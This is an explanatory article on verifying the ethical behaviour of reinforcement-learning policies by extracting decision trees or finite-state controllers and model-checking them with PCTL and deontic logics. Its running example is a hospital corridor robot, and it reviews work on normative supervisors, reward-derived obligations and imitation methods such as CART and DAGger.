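# Extracting decision trees and finite automata from neural policies to model-check ethical properties

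## What is extracted, what is checked, and why a substitute is used

Model checking algorithmically tests whether every behaviour of a formal model satisfies a rule, or computes the probability that the rule is satisfied. Engineers have long used it on protocols and software. It is harder to apply to neural networks that control robots and other agents, because deriving a network's long-run behaviour from its numerical weights takes a lot of computation. One response is to train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the network, and to run the model checker on the surrogate, which is usually a decision tree or finite-state controller. Most studies check safety properties such as avoiding collisions. Few check an explicitly ethical obligation, such as a duty to give way, so the evidence on how well the method works comes largely from work on safety.

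### A robot in a corridor

A delivery robot in a hospital corridor, for example, observes at each step whether a person is ahead, how far away they are, and whether its load is urgent. It can drive on or pull over to the wall, and it must give way to people. If distances come in whole metres from one to five, the robot has only twelve possible observations: an empty corridor or a person at one of five distances, each with an urgent or ordinary load.

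A *policy* is a rule that picks an action from what an agent observes, such as "pull over if a person is within two metres, otherwise drive on". Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent towards actions that earn reward. The resulting policy is usually a neural network, and nobody wrote down the rule it follows. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) distinguishes deterministic policies, which always pick the same action for a given observation, from stochastic ones, which may pick different actions with certain probabilities.

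Whether the robot ever blocks anyone depends on the people in the corridor as well as on the policy. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models how those people might move as the robot acts. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what follows each action, and labels that mark states of interest. The corridor's MDP might specify that if a person is three metres ahead and the robot drives on, then at the next step the person is one metre ahead with probability 0.8 and has turned into a side room with probability 0.2. The label *blocked* could mark every state in which a person is one metre away and the robot is not at the wall.

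Once a policy has fixed the actions, only the probabilities remain, and the MDP becomes a *Markov chain*. For a stochastic policy π the chance of moving from state s to state s′ is a weighted sum over actions:

P′(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

Gross and Spieker illustrate this with four states. From state A, the action "up" leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with 0.8, while "down" leads to C with 0.4 and to D with 0.6. Their policy picks "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with 0.7. The chain therefore moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, to C with 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, and to D with 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

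The result depends on which of the two models one checks. The tutorial by Volk and colleagues uses a children's game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The best achievable chance of picking all the cherries in time is about 0.91, but under the policy that is best for winning the whole game, it is about 0.77. Assessing a particular trained robot requires a number like the second, which describes one way of playing rather than the best the game allows.

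One kind of surrogate is a *decision tree policy*, which chooses an action through a sequence of threshold tests on named features. For example, a tree for the robot might have it drive on if no person is ahead or if the person is more than two metres away. If the person is nearer, the robot drives on when its load is urgent and pulls over when it isn't. A reader can see from the last branch that the robot never gives way when its load is urgent. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cites studies with human subjects in which trees were easier to interpret than neural policies. This advantage shrinks as trees grow. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) extracted trees with about 1,800 tests each from the policies of simulated drones. Finding a bad branch by reading a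 tree that large is impractical, which is one reason to use a model checker.

A tree of this kind has no memory, so if a nurse steps out of view behind a linen trolley, the robot observes an empty corridor and drives on. A *finite-state controller* is a policy with a finite number of memory states. It uses its current memory state and the latest observation to choose an action and the next memory state. Two memory states are enough to handle this case. When the robot observes a person within two metres, it pulls over to the wall and switches from "clear" to "person seen". If the next observation is an empty corridor, it stays at the wall for one more step and then switches back to "clear".

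### Formulas about time

Dennis's *Verifiable Machine Ethics* describes a decision maker with two rules: if you believe there is an obstacle, stop; if you believe there is a path, follow it. Each belief is either present or absent, so there are four possible inputs. A model checker goes through all four and establishes that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. Ordinary testing could do the same with four inputs. Model checking has an advantage when the model has thousands of states and the property concerns sequences of them, because it covers every sequence the model allows rather than only those somebody tested.

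Properties of sequences need operators for time, such as those defined on the page *The P operator* in the manual of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. G ("always") holds of a run if the condition is true in every state along it. F ("eventually") requires the condition in at least one state, and F≤k ("within k steps") requires it in at least one state up to step k. For the robot, "always not blocked" is a natural way to express the duty, but "eventually delivered" is also needed, because a robot that stays at the wall all day satisfies the first property without delivering anything.

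*Probabilistic computation tree logic*, or PCTL, adds a bound on the probability:

P≤0.01 [ F≤20 blocked ]

In words, the probability that the robot blocks a person at some point within the next twenty steps is at most one per cent. The part in brackets describes the bad runs, and the part in front limits their total probability. Equivalently, the robot must stay in unblocked states for all twenty steps with probability at least 0.99. Farooq and Iqbal check a formula of the same form for their drones, P≤0.01 [ ◊ collision ], where the diamond is another symbol for "eventually". For a team of five, they obtained a collision probability of 0.3%, so the property held.

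A model checker can compute the probability of reaching a blocked state within k steps using simple, though possibly lengthy, arithmetic. It first gives every blocked state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. It then replaces the value of each unblocked state with the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities, and does this k times. The starting state's final value is the probability.

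On a Markov chain, that answer is a single number. On an MDP, according to PRISM's manual, the same formula becomes a claim about all possible policies. The corridor model would fail it in any layout where people come close, because "always drive on" is a possible policy. That failure would give the hospital no information about the robot it has bought. To check a trained robot, the model must therefore include the robot's policy.

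### Hand-written ethical agents

People had written the decision procedures of the first model-checked ethical agents by hand, so it was easy to put the policy into the model. These agents came from machine ethics, the study of ethical reasoning by computational systems. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built an agent that follows a given ethical policy when it selects a plan, and proved that it executes the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs.

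*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a forerunner of that paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. A manned aircraft is crossing straight ahead. Turning either way risks damage to the unmanned aircraft, but a left turn could also damage the runway lights, while a right turn could also hit a member of staff. The agent has a ranked list of concerns, with a collision with a manned aircraft as the worst outcome, followed by harm to people, damage to airport hardware, and damage to itself. It compares the routes by the concerns they violate and turns left.

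The proofs in that paper cover a different emergency, in which an intruder aircraft keeps approaching head on. The checker explored every order in which the possible evasive manoeuvres might succeed or fail. It showed that whenever the chosen plan violates some concern, each remaining plan violates one at least as serious. Checking each property took between 21 and 25 seconds over 54 model states. The team could state such a property because the agent's program stored its applicable plans, and the concerns each of them violated, as explicit items that a formula can refer to. They had extended the program to store some of these items for the verification.

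The same approach can also show that a rule cannot always be met. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, put a robot and two people on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, and gave each person a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. They could not verify that nobody ever falls in, because in some positions the hole lay between the robot and the person it had to reach. They proved instead that if the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this person has fallen. The corridor robot may need a similar condition, since it cannot pull over where a row of beds occupies the wall. The original experiment used physical robots, but model checking required a finite set of states, so they used a grid instead.

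Later work in this line, some of which *Formal Raising* (2026) reviews, adds deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Unlike a trained network, the agents in the studies by Dennis and her colleagues all have a decision procedure that a person can read.

### Why not check the network itself?

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, contrast top-down systems, which implement an ethical theory, with bottom-up systems, which learn ethical behaviour from data. They think that formal verification of purely bottom-up systems may be beyond current capabilities, but that existing techniques apply where a system learns an explicit representation, such as a set of rules. A surrogate is an attempt to get such a representation from a trained network that lacks one.

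This representation contains less than the aircraft's, though, because a tree has tests and actions but no concerns or reasons. Fisher remarked in slides for a 2015 workshop that verifying a rational agent shows what the system tries to do and why it decided to try. Verifying a tree can show that the robot pulls over when people are near, but not whether it does so out of anything like regard for them, so an ethical rule for a surrogate has to be a rule about conduct.

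Tools for verifying neural networks directly exist and are improving, but the work they must do can grow very quickly with the size of the network. In many networks, a hidden unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input through unchanged otherwise. An exact verifier may have to consider both cases for every unit, and a hundred units allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Good tools rule out most combinations without checking them one by one, but the problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

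Properties that involve a sequence of decisions are harder still to check. A typical task in that competition concerns a single pass through a network, such as whether a small permitted disturbance to a given image can change the predicted class. Giving way involves many passes in a row, with people moving in between. Until a new version appeared in 2026, the competition's standard specification language could not express a property that involves several applications of the same network. Some methods, including Gross and Spieker's, avoid analysing the weights by querying the network in each state they reach, but they have other restrictions.

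A decision tree is much easier to verify than a neural network, because each path through it is a short list of comparisons that existing solvers accept directly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, chose trees because they can represent complex policies but have enough structure to verify efficiently. They extracted a tree from a network that played a toy version of the video game Pong and tried to prove that the tree never loses. The verification found a case in which it does lose, which making the paddle slightly longer fixes. For networks with memory, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, extract a finite-state controller and combine it with a finite model of the environment, so that the result can be checked with existing verification tools.

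### The steps, and the gap they leave

Details differ from study to study, but the method generally runs as follows:

1. Write the rule as a formula over named features and labelled states.
2. Run the network in its environment, record its observations and actions, and train a tree or a controller on the record.
3. Measure the surrogate's *fidelity*, normally the share of sampled states on which it and the network choose the same action.
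4. Combine the surrogate with the MDP, run the model checker, and study any *counterexample*, a concrete behaviour of the checked model that breaks the property.
5. Decide what the result implies for the network.

The order of extraction and checking is not strict. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a loop for controllers in which a failed check leads to either a refined controller or more training data for the network.

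Even if steps 1 to 4 all succeed, what the hospital proves about the tree may not hold for the network. Suppose the checker proves that the tree gives way in every state of the corridor model, and the tree and network agree on 98 of every 100 sampled observations. The two disagreements might be harmless, such as pulling over in an empty corridor, or they might occur when a person is a metre away and the load is urgent. The proof about the tree is the same in both cases. Farooq and Iqbal, whose trees matched their networks on 97.9% of held-out samples, state that they verify an abstraction and not the neural policies directly. If the hospital puts the network in the corridor, it needs to know what, if anything, a proof about the tree establishes about the network.

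## Writing an ethical rule as a property that can be checked

A new porter understands "give way to people" without further explanation, but a model checker can only check whether a robot follows the rule if it is written as a formula. Whoever writes the formula has to decide what counts as giving way, how soon the robot must do it and how much failure to tolerate, and so makes some of the ethical decisions before any checking starts.

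### Five rules for the corridor

A prohibition is the easiest rule to write. The previous section's "always not blocked" is written G ¬blocked. One blocked state in one run violates it, even if a child ran out of a side room and no robot could have moved in time.

An obligation usually has a trigger and a deadline. Let *near* mark the states in which a person is within two metres, and *wall* those in which the robot is at the wall. "If someone is near, be at the wall within two steps" becomes:

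G (near → F≤2 wall)

Without the deadline, a robot that pulled over an hour later would satisfy the formula. Even with the deadline, the formula still allows the robot to pull over and then pull out again while the person is squeezing past. Preventing this requires another operator, U ("until"), and a label *clear* for states with nobody within two metres. The robot must then reach the wall and satisfy "wall U clear", which means staying there until the person has gone.

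PCTL requires a probability bound around each temporal operator, as the grammar that Makarova and Abbas (2025) give in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* makes clear. The deadline rule therefore becomes a claim inside a claim:

P≥1 [ G (near → P≥0.95 [ F≤2 wall ]) ]

In words, with probability 1, whenever someone is near, the robot has at least a 95% chance of reaching the wall within two steps.

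The earlier rule P≤0.01 [ F≤20 blocked ] is less strict than it sounds because it covers only twenty steps. If the robot drives a hundred such stretches a day, each with an independent 1% chance of blocking someone, the chance that it blocks at least one person that day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Priorities arise when two rules conflict. Suppose the hospital also wants urgent loads to keep moving. With X for "at the next step" and ∧ for "and", the two rules are:

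G (near → X wall)
G (urgent → X ¬wall)

No robot can obey both when a person is near and the load is urgent, which is the case in two of its twelve possible observations. If giving way takes priority, the second rule needs an exception:

G (urgent ∧ ¬near → X ¬wall)

*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) describes this way of encoding priorities and calls it possible but tedious, because each rule has to list everything that can override it. The ranking matters more than the notation because it can change whether a policy complies. The small tree from the previous section drives on when a person is near and the load is urgent, which breaks the rules under this ranking but satisfies them under the opposite one.

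Equal treatment is a different sort of rule because no single run can show whether the robot follows it. Suppose the robot can also detect whether a person wears a staff uniform, and the hospital wants it to treat staff and visitors alike. If the robot drives at a visitor, it may be discriminating against visitors, or it may drive at staff in the same way.

No formula about single runs can express this rule. Such a formula classifies each run as acceptable or unacceptable, and a robot passes if all its runs are acceptable. Suppose the robot meets one person per episode. A robot that gives way to everyone and a robot that gives way to no one both treat people equally, so the formula must accept every run of either. A third robot gives way to staff but does not give way to visitors. Each of its runs is also a run of one of the first two robots, so the formula accepts it too, even though it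 breaks the rule.

Computer scientists call properties that compare runs *hyperproperties*. PCTL only partly helps, because it compares each probability with a fixed number. It can require a blocking probability of at most 1% for staff and at most 1% for visitors, but it can't compare the two probabilities with each other. For a tree without memory, one can simply compare its actions on each pair of observations that differ only in the uniform. Five distances and two kinds of load give ten such pairs. For a controller with memory, one can build a larger model containing two copies of the corridor, identical except for the uniform, in which the people make the same movements. An ordinary formula can then check that the two robots always choose the same action.

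### The facts a rule depends on

The equal-treatment rule needed a new feature because a formula can refer to uniforms only if the corridor model includes them. Whether the robot can sense a feature also matters. Suppose the environment model records who uses a walking frame, but the robot's sensors report only distance. The checker can then test the rule "leave extra room for people with walking frames", but the robot can obey it only by leaving extra room for everybody.

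Most ethical terms are harder to define from sensor data than "walking frame" is. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) uses an example from the maze game Pac-Man. The player normally avoids the ghosts, but after it eats a special pellet they become "scared" and it can eat them for points. The team imposed the rule that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but their agent had no concept of eating. It received positions and a flag for scared ghosts, and it could take five actions. The team therefore added rules of the form "x counts as y", under which moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and could reach the cell to the north. Because the ghosts move at the same time as Pac-Man, the team chose a cautious definition that covers any move that might end in eating one.

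The definition still missed a case. In a variant where only the blue ghost was off limits, Pac-Man ate a blue ghost during a trial of 100 games without breaking any rule. Pac-Man and the ghost had moved into the special pellet's cell at the same moment. The ghost was not yet scared when Pac-Man chose its move, so the move did not count as eating. A correct proof that this agent obeys its rules would therefore not have guaranteed that it never eats a blue ghost.

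Actions cause a related difficulty, because labels usually mark states. Neufeld gives the example of a driver who must sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into the lane. Defining sounding the horn by its effect, as a state with a swerving car followed by a state without one, misses the case in which the driver sounds the horn and the other car keeps coming. It also wrongly includes the case in which the other car corrects itself while the driver does nothing. The usual solution is to store the last action in the state, which makes the model larger.

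### What "ought" adds

The formula G ¬blocked describes what happens, so it is equally true of a robot that keeps a duty and of one that has no such duty but by chance never meets anyone. Deontic logic is designed to express this difference.

Neufeld proves that "ought" cannot be defined within linear temporal logic, the standard language for describing single runs. Suppose a formula stood for "the robot ought to give way", so that exactly the runs that comply with this duty satisfy it. Its negation would stand for "the robot need not give way", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every run complies with it. A run in which the robot gives way would therefore comply with both the duty and the permission, and would have to satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible.

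Permissions also produce odd results in practice. If "forbidden" means "never happens", then "permitted" means "eventually happens". A rule that if the robot may use the staff lift, it may also use the service door then becomes a claim that if the robot ever uses the lift, it will at some time use the door. Neufeld takes this problem from a 2015 puzzle by the logician Guido Governatori.

Temporal logic can still describe the runs that comply. G (near → X wall) picks out the runs in which the robot gives way, which is enough for model checking, although the formula doesn't express that giving way is obligatory. Neufeld's dissertation presents an algorithm that automates the translation. It goes through every combination of labels, works out which duties apply after all exceptions and priorities, and produces a formula that rules out every combination in which a duty is unmet. Each extra label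 doubles the number of combinations.

The approach fails for *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which arise only after a breach. Suppose the hospital adds the rule that if the robot has blocked someone, it must be at the wall at the next step:

G (blocked → X wall)

Every run that satisfies G ¬blocked also satisfies the new rule, because it never triggers that rule. Adding the new rule to the prohibition therefore has no effect. If the hospital replaces the prohibition with the new rule, the robot may block people any number of times, as long as it moves aside each time. Neufeld proves both results for any such pair of duties that does not interact with other rules. The best-known illustration is the puzzle of the gentle murderer, who ought not to kill but ought to kill gently if he does.

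A hospital would want to rank a robot that never blocks anyone first, one that blocks people but moves aside second, and one that blocks people and stays put last. A single yes-or-no formula can only divide them into two groups. Checking the two formulas separately distinguishes all three, since the robots fail none, one and two of them respectively. A probability threshold also helps, because a robot can then pass the first rule despite rare breaches, and the second duty applies to those breaches. But the formulas don't show that moving aside is only second best, so whoever reads the results has to know that already.

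Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, put the deontic part in the model instead. They label the actions of an aircraft taxiing to take-off as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, delete the transitions that involve a forbidden action, and then check ordinary temporal properties, such as whether some path leads to take-off. Even with forty obstacles, no query took longer than 116 milliseconds. This is a reasonable way to find an acceptable plan, but it does not test a trained policy, because with the forbidden moves deleted, the check cannot show whether the policy would make one.

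### Exceptions and lesser evils

Neufeld and colleagues argue that agents need a logic built for rules with exceptions, priorities and contrary-to-duty obligations, because learned policies do not easily capture these. They also want to change the rules without retraining the agent. Their *normative supervisor* sits between the agent's sensors and its policy. At each step, a theorem prover works out which actions comply, using defeasible deontic logic, in which new information can override a conclusion. The policy then chooses among the compliant actions.

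If no action complies, the supervisor selects the lesser evil. It treats each action in turn as obligatory, counts the rules that then apply, subtracts those defeated by that assumption, and keeps the actions with the highest score. A single temporal formula cannot supply this kind of ranking. The team also tested a contrary-to-duty rule under which Pac-Man must be standing still if it eats a ghost. In one recorded position, every available move counted as eating a ghost, and with the rule added, the supervisor recommended only standing still.

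In 1,000 games, an unsupervised agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate about 1.74 per game and won 90.9% of the time. Under supervision, it ate about 0.04 per game and won 90.7% of the time. The team also proved that only two kinds of position leave Pac-Man without a compliant move, such as being caught in a passage between two scared ghosts. But the supervisor looks only one step ahead, so it does nothing to keep Pac-Man out of these positions.

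Two of their variations show how a rule can go wrong. When they allowed Pac-Man to eat ghosts freely after its first violation, the number of ghosts eaten more than doubled. They think the rewards for eating those later ghosts taught the agent to get into positions where it had to violate the rule. When they forbade entry to whole regions around the special pellets, Pac-Man ate no ghosts but lost every game, because some of the food it needed was in those regions. The corridor robot that stays at the wall all day fails in the same way.

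This evidence comes mostly from games the agent played. The supervisor filters actions as the agent runs, which does not prove anything about a policy in advance. Such a proof requires a deontic logic with a model checker.

### Obligations derived from rewards

In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced such a logic, called Expected Act Utilitarianism, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*. It derives obligations from the agent's reward, whereas the approaches above start from a list of rules. They argue that every choice of reward contains ethical and social values, usually unstated, and they want to make those values explicit. Despite its name, the logic does not assume utilitarian ethics.

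The logic represents the future as a branching tree, in which an action closes some branches and leaves others open. An agent α *sees to it that* A is true, written [α cstit: A], if A holds on every branch that its action leaves open. In the corridor model, if the robot drives on towards a person three metres away, it blocks them at the next step with probability 0.8, so it doesn't see to it that the person stays unblocked. But A can be a PCTL formula that includes a probability, so the robot does see to it that the person has at least a 20% chance of staying unblocked. If it pulls over instead, it sees to it that it doesn't block them.

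An obligation, written ⊗[α cstit: A], holds if every *optimal* action guarantees A. The value of an action K at a decision point m is

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · max Q(K′)

where the sum runs over the decision points m′ that may follow, and K′ ranges over the actions available there. In words, it is the average value of what may come next, assuming that the agent then does the best it can. When the value of a branch is a discounted sum of rewards, the optimal actions are the same ones that reinforcement learning aims for.

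Suppose that arriving on time is worth 10 points to the robot and arriving late, after pulling over, is worth 6. Blocking someone incurs a penalty c, so driving on, which blocks the person with probability 0.8, is worth 10 − 0.8c. With a penalty of 4, driving on is worth 6.8 and is the only optimal action. The robot then has no obligation to keep clear of the person. It is even obliged to block them with a probability of at least 0.8, because its optimal action does so. With a penalty of 6, driving on is worth only 5.2, and the robot ought to pull over. In this logic, "ought" means "follows from maximising the reward". That meaning is useful to a hospital checking whether its reward encourages the right conduct, but it is not what the hospital means when it tells the robot to give way.

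The definition also rules out conflicting obligations. If an agent ought to ensure both A and not-A, its optimal action would have to guarantee a contradiction. The definition therefore cannot represent urgent loads and people in the way as creating conflicting obligations, because the reward values already determine which takes priority.

A designer may not know which obligations to look for. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagine a nurse robot that is obligated to help patients, as expected, but also to speed away afterwards some of the time. Listing all of an agent's obligations can produce more than 100,000 formulas, most of them trivial, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built a search tool that learns which ones a designer finds interesting. In a pilot study, four graduate students gave the tool's suggestions an average score of 66 out of 100, against 13 for random valid formulas. The study used a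 small grid with a goal and a cliff. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge that this grid has no ethical content and suggest using systems whose labels have more ethical meaning.

### From one action to a whole policy

The 2022 logic covers only the agent's next action. Pulling over now guarantees little about the next twenty steps if the robot may pull out again in front of someone. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) therefore adds the *strategic obligation*, ⊗[α s-stit: A]. It holds if, for every optimal policy, A is true on every branch that remains possible when the agent follows that policy for all time.

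Their algorithm checks this in three steps:

1. Find the optimal policy by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow, always assuming the best action, until the numbers settle.
2. Delete every action that this policy does not choose.
3. Call Storm, a probabilistic model checker, to test the PCTL formula on what remains.

The definition and the program differ slightly when several policies are optimal. The definition requires all of them to satisfy the formula, while the program breaks the tie and checks only one. The paper notes that the program could be modified to check them all.

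Makarova and Abbas later distinguished having an obligation from meeting it. An agent *has* an obligation if its optimal policy satisfies the formula, which is what the algorithm establishes, and *meets* the obligation if it actually acts optimally. They also note that the approach can be circular. Some requirements may be impossible to capture with a reward that adds up step by step. Designers would then need a logical formula to state which futures are best, but that formula was supposed to follow from the reward. In their own method, the reward describes only the robot's task, and the rule is a separate constraint.

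### The drone and the cart

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material across a windy city to a hospital. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in another direction. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses one point everywhere else. The shortest route passes over a children's playground, which the designers want it to avoid:

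⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75 [ ¬◊ playground ]]

The diamond again means "eventually". Because of the wind, no policy can avoid the playground with a probability above 0.998. The policy with the highest reward avoids it with a probability close to zero, so under the logic's definition this drone has no obligation to avoid the playground. The designers impose the obligation instead, and in this part of the 2024 paper they change the policy to fit it.

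The reward-maximising policy has an expected utility of 142. One method of changing it brought the probability of avoiding the playground close to 1 and the utility to just under 110. Another method optimised for the reward when that probability was above 0.75 and for the rule when it was below. This kept the utility near 120 and the probability around 0.75. A threshold of 0.75 allows the drone to cross the playground on one flight in four, and the second method used almost all of that allowance. An optimised agent is likely to operate close to any such threshold.

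They also considered letting the drone cross the playground after its cargo had passed inspection at a checkpoint. A policy that visited the checkpoint scored under 40. The drone had no memory, so it couldn't switch to the shorter route after the visit. Rules often refer to the past ("once the cargo has been inspected", "if you have already blocked this person"), and they work properly only if the state records the past event.

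The logic can handle a contrary-to-duty obligation, because the model includes the states that follow a breach. In a version of the example with a high reward at the checkpoint, the drone ought to reach the checkpoint at the next step with probability at least 0.7. If it slips north towards the playground, it ought to return to the start with probability at least 0.6. This second obligation was checked by forcing the drone north and testing from there. Testing from the breach avoids the problem with G (blocked → X wall), which a flawless agent satisfies trivially. However, the second obligation holds because going back gives the drone another chance at the reward, so a robot would have a duty to make amends in this sense only if doing so increased its reward.

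To show that the algorithm can handle larger models, they applied it to cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. The model had 50,000 states with 15 actions each, and more than three million transitions. They wrote 20 formulas about the angle of the pole and the position of the cart, such as the claim that the angle stays in the middle fifth of its range with probability at least 0.1. The published table covers seven of these, and each obligation took between 21 and 25 seconds to check. The table doesn't show which obligations held.

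The method can therefore handle tens of thousands of states, but the test involved neither an ethical rule nor a trained neural network. The paper's abstract describes models of this type as accurate abstractions of neural policies. The cart-pole model, however, was built from data that a random policy collected, and the tested policy was the optimal one for that model, computed by value iteration. The results show what the reward implies in that model. A network trained on the same reward might behave differently, because training rarely reaches the exact optimum and the model only approximates the real system.

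The procedure would need little change to test a surrogate. One would skip the first step and, in the second, keep the actions the tree chooses. The result would describe what the tree does rather than what it ought to do. Running both versions would help locate a fault. If the optimal policy gives way and the tree doesn't, something went wrong in training or extraction. If the optimal policy doesn't give way either, the reward is at fault, and training the network better would not help.

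### Who decides that the rule is right

Makarova and Abbas concede that choosing a threshold of 0.5 over 0.51 can look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive such numbers from component failure rates and a broader argument about what is acceptable in a given use. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say the threshold should come from a risk analysis and reflect how much risk stakeholders will accept. The hospital can use failure rates to work out what is achievable, but not to decide whether one blocked patient a week is acceptable or whether patients should have a say in that decision. Neufeld and colleagues ask whether engineers have the right to make such decisions, and add that social norms change over time.

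One answer is to let the people affected approve the rules. Dennis and Fisher doubt this is enough, because of a smart home they helped to program. The house followed the principle of double effect, which, among other conditions, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. When a fire broke out at night, it was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate people. Having the lights on had a value of −1 because it used electricity, while people's safety had a value of +10. But people needed the lights to see their way out, so a bad consequence was the means to a good one, and the house did not evacuate anyone. Each entry in the model looked sensible, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved the model. They now lean towards treating the electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means to the evacuation.

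They propose two kinds of property for an ethical agent. The first concerns the agent's reasoning, for example that it always chooses the least unethical option according to its own theory. In an earlier project, they and their colleagues checked a robot governed by Asimov's three laws, which rank protecting humans above obeying orders and obeying orders above self-preservation. They proved that the robot chose a task that broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second. The second kind of property concerns particular scenarios in which people agree on the right action. For example, the house should always evacuate its occupants in a fire, day or night, and an aircraft making an emergency landing should use a public road only if no empty field is available.

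A decision tree has no ethical theory to check, but the hospital can still check scenarios alongside the general rule. It can write down situations in which everyone agrees what the robot should do, such as when a patient on crutches is one metre away and the load is urgent, and check the tree against each one. If the tree satisfies the rule but fails a scenario, the rule is probably wrong. If the tree passes both, that is weaker evidence that the rule is right, because the same people may have made the same mistake in both. Similarly, Dennis and Fisher point out that the proof for the Asimov robot showed that the program followed its ranking of the laws, but not that the ranking matched what the people affected by the robot value.

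## Extracting a decision tree

The simplest way to extract a tree is to fit it to a record of the network's own trips. Researchers call this plain imitation or behaviour cloning. Suppose the corridor robot's record has twenty rows, each with the distance to the nearest person, the kind of load, and the action the network chose.

The usual fitting method is CART, short for "classification and regression trees". It starts with all the rows in one group and tries every test that compares a feature with a threshold. It keeps the test that leaves the actions in the two resulting groups least mixed. It then treats each of those groups in the same way, until a group contains only one action or the tree reaches a size limit. Vasić, Petrović and colleagues (2022), in *MoËT*, describe a common measure of mixing, the Gini index:

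G = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of the group's rows that have action k. The index is 0 if every row has the same action and 0.5 if the rows are split evenly between two actions.

Suppose the network pulled over in eight of the twenty rows, all of which had a person within two metres and an ordinary load. It drove on in the other twelve. Two of those had a person within two metres and an urgent load, and ten had nobody that close, four of them with urgent loads. The index for the whole record is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. Testing for a person within two metres gives one group of ten with an index of 0.32 and another of ten with an index of 0, so the average is 0.16. Testing for an urgent load gives an average of about 0.34, so CART tests the distance first. In the group with a person nearby, it then tests the load, which separates the actions perfectly and produces the small tree from the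 first section.

CART chooses each test without looking ahead to later ones, so it can miss a smaller tree that fits equally well. But plain imitation has a more serious problem for verification.

### States the network never visits

The tree above reproduces every row of its record, but all the rows come from trips on which the network was driving. Once the tree drives, its own mistakes can lead to states that the record doesn't cover, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

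Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let J be a policy's expected total cost over T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the rate at which the imitator disagrees with the expert in states the expert visits. Then

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

A first mistake has a probability of about ε at each of the T steps, and it can spoil up to T steps. With a horizon of 20 steps and 98% agreement, the number of spoiled steps can reach 20² × 0.02 = 8 on average. If mistakes had no lasting effect, it would be 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. The bound is a worst case, but in some problems the number of spoiled steps does grow with the square of the horizon.

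Ross and his co-authors saw a version of this when they trained a simple linear controller to imitate a near-optimal planner in the video game Super Mario Bros. The controller often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its recorded games contained no examples of getting free. Recording more of its games didn't help, because they lacked those examples too.

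Gaps in the training data are easy to overlook in a tree, because the tree assigns an action to every observation. If the network always kept the robot at least a metre from people, the tree's action at closer distances would come from a leaf that CART had fitted to larger ones.

### Labelling the states the tree visits

Ross and colleagues fill the gap with an algorithm called DAgger, for "dataset aggregation". In its simplest form, applied to a tree, it works like this:

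1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of those states with the action the network would take there.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree that does best on fresh runs.

If a tree drives too close to people, the next round of data includes what the network would do in that position. In a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, a linear controller trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds. Without DAgger, training on more laps from the same human driver did not improve the controller, because most of the laps were alike.

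The corresponding guarantee is

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + u·T·ε + a constant

Here ε is the error of the best available imitator on the states collected over all the rounds, and u is the most that one departure from the expert's choice can worsen the result if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the robot can recover within a step or two, u is small and the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to T. But if one mistake ruins the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and then the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

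DAgger needs an expert that can label any state on request, which is tedious for a human driver but easy for a network. DAgger also has to run half-trained trees, so the hospital would need a simulator for the early rounds.

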